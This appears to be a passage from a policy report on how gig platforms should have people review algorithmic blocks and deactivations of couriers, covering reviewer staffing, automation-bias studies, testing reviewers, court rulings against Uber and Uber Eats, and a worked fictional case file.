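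A platform can employ its reviewers or pay a contractor, such as a call centre, to supply them. A contractor with many clients can probably cover nights, several languages and sudden rises in the number of blocks more cheaply than the platform can.

A platform that outsources review to a call centre may be reluctant to show the centre's staff its riders' location records or the details of its fraud rules. If the platform also keeps the power to restore accounts, the call centre can only pass cases back. If the contract pays per case closed, the call centre has a reason to hurry. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has said that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as Hindi reported in *Green* (2025).

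Contractors' staff are also easier to pressure. The directive's protection could well cover them, but a platform that dislikes a reviewer's overrides can ask the contractor to move that person to another client rather than dismiss them. The reviewer would struggle to prove the reason for the move.

On balance, platforms should review fraud flags and deactivations in-house, because these cases need the most evidence and do the most damage when the decision is wrong. In-house reviewers are not automatically independent, though, especially if they share a manager with the fraud team. An outside call centre could reasonably handle expired documents, where the reviewer mostly has to read a date. If a platform outsources more than that, the contract should give reviewers access to the evidence and the power to restore accounts, and the platform should not pay per case.

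### How many reviewers

Foodinho recorded about 60,000 blocks and deactivations in Italy in 2022. We assume, without measurements, that a review takes 20 minutes and that a full-time reviewer works 1,650 hours a year.

60,000 cases × 20 minutes = 20,000 hours

20,000 hours ÷ 1,650 hours = about 12 full-time reviewers

The answer depends almost entirely on the time per case:

| Assumed time per case | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
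|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2,000 | 1.2 |
| 20 minutes | 20,000 | 12.1 |
| 60 minutes | 60,000 | 36.4 |

A reviewer may be able to check the date on a driving licence in two minutes, but not compare a location record with a rider's explanation. An hour leaves time to phone the rider and the restaurant. Real queues contain both quick and slow cases. If 54,000 blocks took 10 minutes each and 6,000 deactivations took an hour each, the platform would need 15,000 hours of review, or about nine reviewers.

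None of these figures accounts for the time of day. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which is more than five full-time jobs. So even a platform whose cases take two minutes each would need at least five people if it wanted someone to review a block imposed at midnight before morning. Complaints, second reviews and training would take additional hours.

An inspector can also use the number of reviewers to work out how much time they have for each case. If a platform has 60,000 cases and two reviewers with 3,300 working hours between them, they have 3.3 minutes per case. If the platform claims that they read each rider's reply and check the location data, the inspector should ask how they do so in that time.

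### Whether people catch a system's errors

Even with enough time and staff, reviewers may still miss mistakes. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a large experiment on this, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first had about 500 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then used the results to train software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

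The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking and showed each 12 pairs of these applicants. The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair software's grades, and a third saw the generic software's grades.

The professionals followed the generic software as readily as the fair software. The generic software shifted their choices towards men and Germans, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

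Yet the professionals followed even the software's strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their choices earned no more than random ones would have, with or without its help. Bankers who saw the generic software's advice got back about 110 points per loan, but would have got 120 by following it. Although they often rejected its advice, they still took on some of its bias.

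In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They were a small group of volunteers, but their answers suggest that legal protection alone will not make reviewers independent. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that biased recommendations had a much stronger effect. The study gave 528 people four minutes per set of CVs to choose three of five candidates for interview. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

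The difference may come from the evidence participants had. Wilson and colleagues deliberately used CVs of similar quality, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation. The applicants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment differed in income, education and interview scores, which gave the professionals other information to judge by. A reviewer whose file contains little evidence is closer to the position of Wilson's participants and may well go along with the flag.

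How often reviewers catch an error also depends on its type. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which digits were wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the rules for what to count. Reviewers on a platform will probably notice a misread expiry date more often than a misapplied policy.

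A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was small or because participants were already trying. Those who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one missed more errors but made fewer needless corrections. A platform that requires a written justification to override a decision but only a click to confirm it is therefore likely to get more confirmations. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove most of that imbalance.

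### Green's critique and the best reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, and that their overrides often make decisions worse. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems seem safer than they are and let agencies and vendors escape responsibility. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

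The best reply to doubts about human review is that people often fail at oversight because their employers give them poor conditions for it. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which human operators caught automated systems' errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on explaining AI outputs, lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their normal work. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did their usual kind of work.

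That supports choosing reviewers carefully, but expertise only partly protects them from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

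Green is right to put the burden of proof on those who rely on reviewers, so a platform should be able to show that its reviewers catch errors in its own cases. Sterz and colleagues are also right that review does not inevitably fail. A platform can at least change the order in which reviewers see information.

### Judging before seeing the system assessment

In one of two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI that was wrong about the last of three cases. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when participants saw them before making their own judgement.

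Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the same idea on trainee teachers in China. Of the 240 participants, 160 received AI advice on how to respond to 12 classroom situations, and half of the advice was wrong. Those who had judged first had 1.9 times the odds of reaching the right answer when the advice was wrong, but 0.82 times the odds when it was right. The second difference could be due to chance, but the study was not designed to rule out a real reduction.

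Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the software's assessment may be less accurate when the software is right. This matters because a platform's software should be wrong much less than half the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers who see the assessment first decide correctly in 50% of cases when it is wrong and 80% when it is right. Under Yan's ratios, judging first would change these figures to about 66% and 77%, so it would raise overall accuracy only if the software was wrong in more than about 18% of cases. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Judging first makes sense at a much lower error rate for deactivations, where a wrong decision can take away someone's livelihood, but it is probably not worth the extra effort for expired documents.

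If the queue contains only flagged accounts, reviewers know that the software flagged each account before they open the file, even if the fraud score is hidden. The experiments avoided this problem. To avoid it in practice, a platform would have to mix in some accounts that the software had not flagged. At 20 minutes each, one such account for every ten flagged ones would take about 2,000 hours a year, or the time of 1.2 more reviewers.

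### How far the results carry over to gig work

None of these experiments tested platform staff on account blocks, so the percentages do not carry over directly. Hiring and lending decisions depend on predictions of how someone will behave, whereas many blocks depend on something that has already happened, such as whether a rider reached the customer's door. A reviewer can check that against records, which should make errors easier to catch. But it is much harder to tell from the records whether a rider stopped for fifteen minutes because of a puncture or in an attempt to cheat.

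Other differences suggest that platform reviewers could do worse. A participant in an experiment works for a session, while a reviewer sees similar flags for months and may stop looking closely. The researchers also designed their systems to make frequent mistakes, and people tend to miss rare ones. The Joint Research Centre's participants earned more when they chose well. A platform reviewer who restores a cheat's account may hear about it from the fraud team, but one who confirms a wrong block may hear nothing unless the rider complains.

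Public services resemble gig platforms more closely than hiring does. Officials, like platform reviewers, work through many cases with a score in front of them, and in both settings the people affected have little bargaining power. Green's critique therefore applies fairly well to platforms. Platforms also have a commercial interest in the result.

Automation bias probably carries over to these reviewers, but its strength will vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Each platform therefore has to measure it among its own reviewers.

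### Testing reviewers with planted cases

The most direct way to test reviewers is to put cases with known answers into their queue without telling them which ones they are. These cases should use invented accounts so that a wrong answer does not block a real person. The test needs both correct and wrong flags, because a reviewer who overturns everything would get full marks if every flag were wrong.

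The test cases also have to be hard enough. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 100 errors in psychology papers to see whether AI reviewers would spot them. The first errors were too easy, and making better ones meant deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. A platform could likewise leave the restaurant's handover time out of a file about a late delivery. A good reviewer would ask for the missing time before deciding.

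A scored test needs correct answers settled in advance. Yan had seven experts judge each classroom situation and gave priority to revising those on which fewer than 80% agreed. A platform could use a similar panel, made up of experienced reviewers, a lawyer and a riders' representative. Some cases, particularly those about fairness, will still have no agreed answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this makes it hard to prove that a system has unduly influenced a reviewer. Such cases are better discussed in training than used in a scored test.

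With 12 reviewers and 60,000 cases a year, each reviewer handles about 5,000. Adding one planted case per hundred would give each reviewer 50 more a year, or about 17 hours of work. Suppose 25 of the 50 are wrong flags and a reviewer catches 20. That is 80%, but with so few cases the reviewer's true rate could plausibly be from 59% to 93%. A test this size can identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but it is too small to rank the better ones. If the whole team caught 240 of its 300 wrong flags, the range for the team's rate would narrow to about 75% to 84%.

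Planted cases will probably make reviewers look better than they are. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a test of automatic checks on AI answers to database questions. The checks stopped at least 70% of the planted errors of every kind, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI had actually given. The test did not involve human reviewers, but they too are likely to find real mistakes harder to spot than invented ones. A platform should therefore report reviewers' results on planted cases alongside their results on real cases where the truth came out later, for example after a successful complaint.

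If reviewers record a first judgement before seeing the system's output, planted cases can also measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes counting how often people start with the right answer and then change it to match a wrong output. Reviewers who were wrong from the start may need training in the rules, while those who keep abandoning right answers may need a different screen or a manager who does not disapprove of overrides.

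### Second reviews and time per case

Planted cases can only test for mistakes that somebody thought of. To find other mistakes, a second reviewer can decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision. The second reviewer should not see the system's assessment either. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who have seen the same suggestion may overstate the quality of their work. When the two reviewers disagree, a third person can examine the case and may find that the cause was an unclear rule rather than carelessness.

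High agreement can also be an accident. If two reviewers each confirm 95% of flags at random, they will agree in 90.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If those reviewers actually agreed in 93% of cases, kappa would be (0.93 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.26. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so 93% agreement here would be only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

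Time per case is easy to record but hard to interpret. Beck and colleagues found no link between time and accuracy in a simple comparison. When they allowed for other factors, slower participants were more accurate, but also rejected more figures that were correct. Managers should not score reviewers by their average time per case. Very short times are still a useful warning, since nobody can read a location record and a rider's reply in eight seconds. A log of which documents the reviewer opened would be better evidence.

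### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of system assessments that reviewers replace, is the figure that a platform can produce most easily. Suppose the software raises 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong, and four reviewers each decide all of them:

| Reviewer's approach | Wrong flags overturned (of 100) | Correct flags overturned (of 900) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
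| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Reads the evidence | 85 | 15 | 10% |
| Overturns one in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Nearly always believes the rider | 95 | 305 | 40% |

The reviewer who reads the evidence and the one who picks at random have the same override rate, but the first leaves 15 innocent riders blocked and the second leaves 90. The reviewer who trusts riders most leaves only five blocked, but also restores 305 accounts that the software had flagged correctly. That many wrong restorations might be acceptable when the flag is for a suspected late delivery, but not when it is for a suspected assault.

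A low rate of disagreement with a system can be hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues report that Catalan officials disagreed with RisCanvi, a system they use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the people it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. The officials may well have been rubber-stamping its assessments. But the 3.2% seems to cover all of the assessments, and the system may have been right about most of the prisoners it classed as low-risk.

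Frequent disagreement with the software does not show that reviewers are thinking well. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment went against the software's strongest advice almost half the time and chose no better than chance.

Changes in the override rate can be more informative than its level. If the rate falls from 12% to 3% in the month after a platform introduces a speed target, and neither the software nor the mix of cases has changed, the reviewers have probably stopped reading the files.

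## Deciding an individual case

When software flags a worker, a person has to decide whether immediate action is needed, collect the evidence, tell the worker what the accusation is and wait for an answer. The reviewer can decide the case and give written reasons only after completing these steps. If the worker contests the decision, someone else should review the case afresh, and the platform should correct its mistakes. An early mistake usually undermines the later steps. For example, a worker who doesn't know what the accusation is cannot answer it.

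Davide, a fictional courier, delivers food in Turin. At 8.41 p.m. on Friday 26 February 2027 he marks an order as delivered, and the customer soon reports that it hasn't arrived. Davide's phone was 180 metres from the customer's address at the time, so the software flags possible fraud.

### The flag and the interim measure

A flag is a reason to look at a case, but its label can make it look like a conclusion. If the label is "delivery not completed", the reviewer starts from a conclusion that nobody has checked. A better label would be "Marked as delivered 180 m from address; customer reports no delivery", because both parts are facts. If the reasons for the final decision repeat the label word for word, the reviewer may have added nothing.

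Next, a person decides whether to block Davide's account during the review, based on the harm that could follow in the next few days if he keeps working. For one missing meal, that harm is very small, so the platform can refund the customer and let him continue. An allegation of assault justifies an immediate block. For cases in between, a smaller measure is often enough, such as withholding cash orders from a rider who is already carrying too much cash from customers.

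Platforms are likely to block riders too readily, since they lose little by blocking one when others are free to work. One sign of this is that every kind of flag leads to a block of the same length. Another is that the platform later clears a large share of the riders it blocked.

Foodinho's two-letter process for suspected fraud was better than its automatic blocks for excess cash or expired documents, which the software imposed without first asking the rider anything. But Foodinho suspended riders with the first letter, before hearing from them, and with the second it closed the account of anyone who had not answered within six days. Silence is weak evidence of fraud, because a rider may be ill or may not check for messages in an app that no longer offers any work.

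The simpler blocks need a different remedy from the fraud cases. A platform knows months ahead when a driving licence will expire, so it can send reminders and have someone check the new document before the old one expires. A six-day exchange of letters would not help when the only issue is an expiry date. Italy's 72-hour exception for automatic suspensions might cover an expired licence, on safety grounds, but it seems unlikely to cover an ordinary excess of cash.

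### The evidence file

The reviewer should collect evidence that could clear the worker as well as evidence against them. For Davide, that includes the phone's estimate of its location error, his calls to the customer and any contact he had with support that night.

More results from the same software may add little evidence, as the dispute between Pa Edrissa Manjang and Uber Eats illustrates. Manjang had delivered food in Oxfordshire since November 2019, and the app regularly asked him for selfies, which facial-recognition software checked. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches" in his photos, according to Bates Wells, the law firm that represented him.

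The word "continued" may make the evidence sound stronger than it is. If software wrongly rejects 2% of genuine selfies and the errors are random, three wrong rejections in a row would happen about eight times in a million (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02), and a reviewer could reasonably suspect that someone else was using the account. But if the software recognizes one man's face poorly and rejects half of his selfies, three in a row will happen one time in eight. Repeating the check does not show which is true, so the reviewer has to look at the photographs or ask the worker to show an identity document on a video call.

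Manjang brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation in October 2021. Uber Eats tried to have the claim struck out, but a judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed the refusal in September 2023 (Moss, 2024, *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*). The two sides settled for an undisclosed sum before a full hearing. Manjang got his account back and was still working for Uber Eats when the settlement became public in March 2024, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

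Uber said that its identity check included "robust human review", according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver’s biometric ID verification discrimination case*. Manjang's case was settled, so no tribunal decided whether he had received such a review or whether the software had discriminated against him. The settlement came nearly two and a half years after the claim, whereas a reviewer could have checked his identity by video link much sooner.

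The European Union's Platform Work Directive bans platforms from establishing a worker's identity by comparing biometric data with the stored data of people in a database. It probably still allows them to compare a selfie with the same worker's own photograph, which is arguably a different operation, so platforms will still need people to review mismatches.

### Notice and time to answer

A notice should tell the worker what the platform thinks happened, when, and what evidence it has. A notice that says only "Suspicious activity on your account" does none of this. Davide needs to know which order it was, that his phone seemed to be 180 metres away, and that the customer reported not receiving it.

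The Australian Fair Work Commission's ruling in *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) shows how a vague notice can ruin a review. Khan had delivered for Uber Eats since November 2022. In July 2025 a customer complained that, at one in the morning on a dark road, he had asked whether she was alone, whether she had family nearby and for her Snapchat. Uber Eats blocked his account and told him it had received a report of "inappropriate behaviour".

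Two days later an employee phoned him, but would give him only the date. Khan had made 15 to 20 deliveries that night. He guessed that the complaint came from a male customer who had seemed drunk and angry, and described that incident. The complaint had come from a woman, but neither the employee nor the colleague who phoned after Khan repeated the story in writing told him he had the wrong incident.

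Just after midnight on 20 July, Uber Eats restored his access with a warning. At 1.24 that afternoon another team sent him a preliminary notice of deactivation and suspended him again. The notice accused him of "multiple instances of sexual misconduct", counting a 2024 complaint for which he had already received a warning. The company closed his account on 29 July.

The Commission found the deactivation unfair. It narrowly accepted that the 2024 incident had happened, because the customer had answered follow-up questions consistently and trip data put Khan at the address for about five minutes. The 2025 complaint consisted of a single message, with no sign that the customer had replied to a request for more information. Uber Eats pointed out that neither customer had a history of dubious complaints. The Commission gave that some weight, but noted that a customer without such a history could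 still be making a first false complaint.

Uber Eats had a serious reason to be vague about the complaint, since couriers know where customers live and the company feared they might retaliate. The Commission accepted that concern, but not withholding so much that Khan had no specific allegation to answer. A platform can usually describe the alleged words and the approximate time while withholding the customer's name and address. If those details would still let the courier work out who complained, the platform might leave out the time, but it should at least tell the courier when they are plainly describing the wrong incident.

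Preliminary notices from Uber Eats gave workers seven days to reply and two days to ask for a conversation. A week is reasonable if the worker is still earning. If the account is blocked, the platform should let the worker answer on the first day and decide soon afterwards. Khan replied within a day and then waited eight more days. If the worker hasn't replied by the deadline, someone should try phoning them before deciding on the evidence available.

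Platforms that follow the steps can also win. Fair Work Mate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* summarises a February 2026 decision in which a member of the same tribunal found that Uber had not acted unfairly when it deactivated a driver after four complaints. Uber had sent warnings and preliminary notices and had considered the driver's replies.

### A real decision or a symbolic one

The file should name the person who decides, so that somebody can later explain the decision. In Khan's case, a senior manager could tell the tribunal only that separate teams had restored and then suspended his account on the same day. The worker does not always have to be given the reviewer's full name, because reviewers can face threats too.

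A reviewer's name on a decision proves little by itself. Uber's long dispute with its drivers, heard in Amsterdam, is the leading example of a court examining what the people behind a decision actually did.

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. It argued that software only raised the initial signal, that a specialised risk team then investigated using internal protocols and its own experience, and that an account was closed only if two employees agreed. According to the law firm De Clercq, the Amsterdam District Court accepted in March 2021, based on this explanation, that there had been meaningful human intervention.

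The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four. Uber had not shown that the staff's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words that Fountain Court quotes from the ruling. (Jacob Turner, the barrister who wrote that summary, had advised the drivers' lawyer.)

Uber lacked evidence about these particular cases. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber had protocols requiring staff to examine facts beyond the software's information. But the company did not explain how employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which its risk team in Kraków had spoken to a driver after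 a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation.

The remaining driver lost. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible. That inference is sensible, but an interview shows only that a person took part. A driver may still have no fair chance to answer, as happened to Khan, whom Uber Eats phoned twice.

A rule that two employees must agree may be less strict than it sounds, because the second may simply follow the first. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20% of false flags. Together they would confirm 4% of false flags if they judged independently, but 20% if the second always followed the first. A platform that relies on this rule should therefore be able to show that the second employee opened the evidence before seeing the first employee's answer.

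Uber also refused to explain its fraud detection, arguing that drivers could use the information to evade detection and competitors could exploit it. The court held that withholding everything was disproportionate. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that a company must describe in general terms the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, fully enough for the person to understand the reasons. It can keep other details secret.

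Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to decisions made solely by software. For the driver whom Uber had interviewed, the evidence of human involvement that defeated his main claim also weakened his claim to an explanation. Article 11 of the directive avoids this problem by letting workers ask for an explanation even if the software only supported the decision.

Uber did not comply fully with the ruling. In October 2023, in a case about two drivers from Britain and Portugal, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). Uber replied that the ruling concerned very specific circumstances, that a human team had reviewed the accounts and that it had to protect trade secrets (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands*, 2023).

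A separate Amsterdam judgment, from April 2021, is easy to confuse with this case. It ordered Uber to restore drivers' accounts within a week because the decisions to close them had been solely automated, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But it was a default judgment. The privacy association IAPP noted that Uber had not appeared, and that Uber said it had learned of the case only the week before and that the ruling was "automatic and not considered". The judgment helped the six drivers, but it offers little guidance on what makes a review genuine, because nobody had presented evidence of one.

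In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated deactivations. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French authority, which worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The finding covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

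Uber disputed the finding and said it would appeal. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary fraud suspensions. Even if a person reviewed every case before permanent deactivation, that would not show that a person had decided on the suspension.

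Reviewers can also be unable to act on a worker's reply after reading it. Umair Ayyub, a courier in Canberra, lost his Uber Eats account because his satisfaction rating was below 85%. The process was fully automated up to the preliminary notice. Staff in the Philippines or India then read his reply but could consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include Canberra's parking, traffic or the time needed for apartment deliveries. On appeal in April 2026, the Fair Work Commission ordered Uber Eats to restore his account and held that the decision required the judgement of "a human actor", according to HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*.

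These rulings apply different laws, but together they suggest a practical test:

| Question | Signs of a real decision | Signs of a symbolic one |
|---|---|---|
| Could the reviewer change the outcome? | The reviewer can restore the account without approval | The reviewer can only confirm the flag or pass the case on |
| Was there evidence beyond the flag? | The log shows that the reviewer opened messages, location records or photos | The file holds only the software's output |
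| Could the worker answer the accusation? | The worker's reply is about the right incident | Nobody contacted the worker, or nobody corrected an obvious misunderstanding |
| Could the reviewer consider the answer? | The reasons deal with what the worker said | A fixed list excludes the worker's explanation |
| Can the platform prove it? | It can produce files, including some where the answer changed the result | It can produce only a protocol |

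A platform should have to meet the requirements in every row, because a reviewer who can restore accounts is little help to a worker if the reviewer has to ignore the worker's explanation.

### Written reasons

The reasons given to a worker should identify the facts the decision depends on, so that the worker can challenge it. When the Amsterdam court considered penalties in October 2023, it provisionally found Uber's explanation to another driver sufficient. Uber had told him that an automated rule used the number of rides he had completed, the number of cancelled rides that had earned him a fee, and the ratio between the two. It had also told him that he had collected a disproportionate number of cancellation fees in a short period. A driver who gets this explanation can check the count or point out, for example, that passengers kept cancelling at an airport where the pick-up point had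 moved.

The sentence "You breached our terms by committing fraud" gives the driver nothing to check. A letter that refers back to an earlier notice, as Khan's did, has the same problem if the earlier notice was wrong. Identical paragraphs in hundreds of letters are a sign that nobody is writing reasons for individual cases, although standard wording is harmless when the reason is an expired document.

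Giving reasons late is also a problem. Uber Eats decided to deactivate Ayyub on 3 June 2025 but did not send the final notice until 8 July, and the Commission also held this delay against the company, according to HCAMag.

### Contesting the decision

The worker should be able to contest the decision with someone who took no part in it. The directive does not clearly require this, but people who review their own decisions have a reason not to find mistakes. If replies to complaints only repeat the original reasons, the second review is probably a formality.

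Workers may also fear that complaining will lose them work. The directive requires countries to protect them from adverse treatment for complaining and to ensure they have access to impartial dispute resolution outside the platform. If a worker shows facts suggesting that the platform ended the contract because they had used their rights, the platform normally has to prove it had another reason.

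Correcting a wrong decision takes more than reactivating the account. In Khan's case the Fair Work Commission ordered Uber Eats to treat him as having worked regularly while he was shut out. Otherwise he would have lost his legal protection, which depends on six months of regular work, and the company could have deactivated him again soon after. He was also entitled to lost pay. The Commission's method for calculating it, from *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), starts with the worker's average weekly earnings before the deactivation, then subtracts any replacement income earned elsewhere and expenses the worker avoided, such as fuel. Hotak could claim the pay he had missed even though Uber had already let him back onto the app.

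### The Article 11 timetable

Suppose the platform closes Davide's account on 1 March 2027, in a country that has copied Article 11 word for word. Davide complains ten days later. The platform has two weeks to reply, so its deadline is 24 days after the closure. But the two weeks for rectification run from "the adoption of the decision", and it is unclear which decision that means.

| Day | Date | What is due |
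|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday 1 March | The closure takes effect and Davide must have the written reasons |
| 10 | Thursday 11 March | The platform receives Davide's complaint |
| 14 | Monday 15 March | Rectification, if "the decision" means the closure |
| 24 | Thursday 25 March | The written reply to the complaint |
| 38 | Thursday 8 April | Rectification, if "the decision" means the outcome of a review that ends on day 24 |

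The wording of Article 11 favours counting the time limit from the closure. Throughout the article, "the decision" is the one the worker is contesting, and the platform's answer to a complaint is a "reply". The duty to rectify also applies even without a complaint, so the time limit makes sense as a limit on how long a platform may leave its own mistake uncorrected.

But the platform would then have to correct the closure ten days before its reply is due. If Davide had complained on day 15, the time to correct the closure would have run out before the platform heard from him. Counting from the outcome of the review avoids this problem, and fits the idea that a platform can correct an infringement only once it has found one. However, it changes the meaning of "the decision" halfway through a sentence, and could leave a worker who has a good case without income for more than five weeks.

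Counting from the closure is the better reading, though a court could well choose the other. A late complaint would not make the duty pointless, because the platform would still have to restore the account and compensate the worker for the damage. Countries still writing their laws could remove the doubt by setting a separate date for late complaints.

The platform should aim to decide Davide's case by day 14. On either reading, it must also act "without delay", so a reviewer who finds the mistake on day 12 should restore the account that day, even if the letter explaining why takes longer.

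### A model file note

The note should separate the facts, the system assessment, the worker's account and the reviewer's reasons. Reviewers who mix them tend to write sentences such as "rider failed to deliver, fraud confirmed", in which a location reading, a software label and a conclusion about honesty all look equally certain. The note below records the second review of Davide's case.

| Part | Entry |
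|---|---|
| Case | Closure of Davide's account on 1 March 2027. Complaint received on 11 March. Reviewer: Elena Conti, who took no part in the closure and can restore accounts without approval. Decided on 15 March. |
| Facts | At 8.41 p.m. on 26 February Davide marked the order as delivered. His phone's location was 180 m from the address, with an estimated error of up to 200 m. He had called the customer twice in the previous five minutes, without an answer. At 8.44 p.m. he sent support a photo of the bag in the hallway of number 14. The customer lives at number 14B, which has a separate entrance, and reported no delivery at 8.58 p.m. Not established: who took the food. |
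| System assessment | Flag for possible fraud. The rule combines a customer's report with a distance of more than 100 m from the address. It ignores the estimated error in the phone's location. |
| Worker's account | By phone on 12 March, Davide said that he had seen only one entrance, that nobody had answered the bell, and that he had left the bag inside because it was raining. He has read this summary and agrees with it. |
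| Reviewer's reasons | The distance is within the phone's margin of error, so it does not show that Davide stayed away from the building. The calls and the photo support his account. The customer's report is probably true as well, because the bag was at the wrong entrance. A mistake about the entrance is more likely than theft and does not justify closure. The first reviewer did not open the support chat. |
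| Outcome | Account restored on 15 March and fraud flag removed. Lost pay: two weeks at an average of €310, less €90 earned instead on another app and €40 saved on fuel, which comes to €490. Written reply sent the same day. |

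## Checking the system's outputs periodically

The second review restored Davide's account and exposed a fault in the fraud rule, which ignores the margin of error in a phone's location. Other couriers may have lost their accounts through the same fault and never complained. To find out how many, someone has to examine many past decisions together. The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires such an evaluation but doesn't specify a method. The steps below are one way to do it.

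| Step | What the platform does | What workers' representatives and their expert contribute |
|---|---|---|
| List | Lists every system and type of decision, with yearly numbers | Compare the list with what workers see in the app and in their own data |
| Set dates | Fixes a schedule and the events that trigger an early check | Report changes that workers notice before the figures show them |
| Sample | Draws cases at random from the complete log | Watch the draw; the expert checks its size and looks for missing cases |
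| Re-decide | Has reviewers decide the sampled cases afresh | Help define a "wrong" decision and explain conditions on the street |
| Compare groups | Compares outcomes and errors between groups of workers | Suggest which groups are at risk and survey workers anonymously |
| Look for change | Compares the results with earlier periods and software versions | The expert repeats the calculations |
| Report | Sends the results to the representatives | Add their own comments, including disagreements |

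The directive lets representatives choose an expert to help them when a platform consults them about a new system or a substantial change. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. But the right is tied to consultation, so a platform could refuse to pay for an expert during a routine evaluation. It could also argue that self-employed riders don't count towards the 250. That argument could matter at a company like Foodinho. In a case before the Tribunale di Milano (2025), a union-appointed safety representative said that 46 office staff had voted in the company's election of safety representatives, while more than 7,000 riders had no vote. An agreement between the platform and the union could settle both points in advance.

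### Listing the systems and setting the dates

The list should record what each system decides, what data it uses, how many decisions it makes a year and when it last changed. Platforms can overlook old parts of their software, as Foodinho did with its fixed rating of 4.5. The directive already requires platforms to give workers' representatives a detailed written description of their systems, including the main parameters and their relative importance. Anything that appears only in the list or only in that description needs an explanation.

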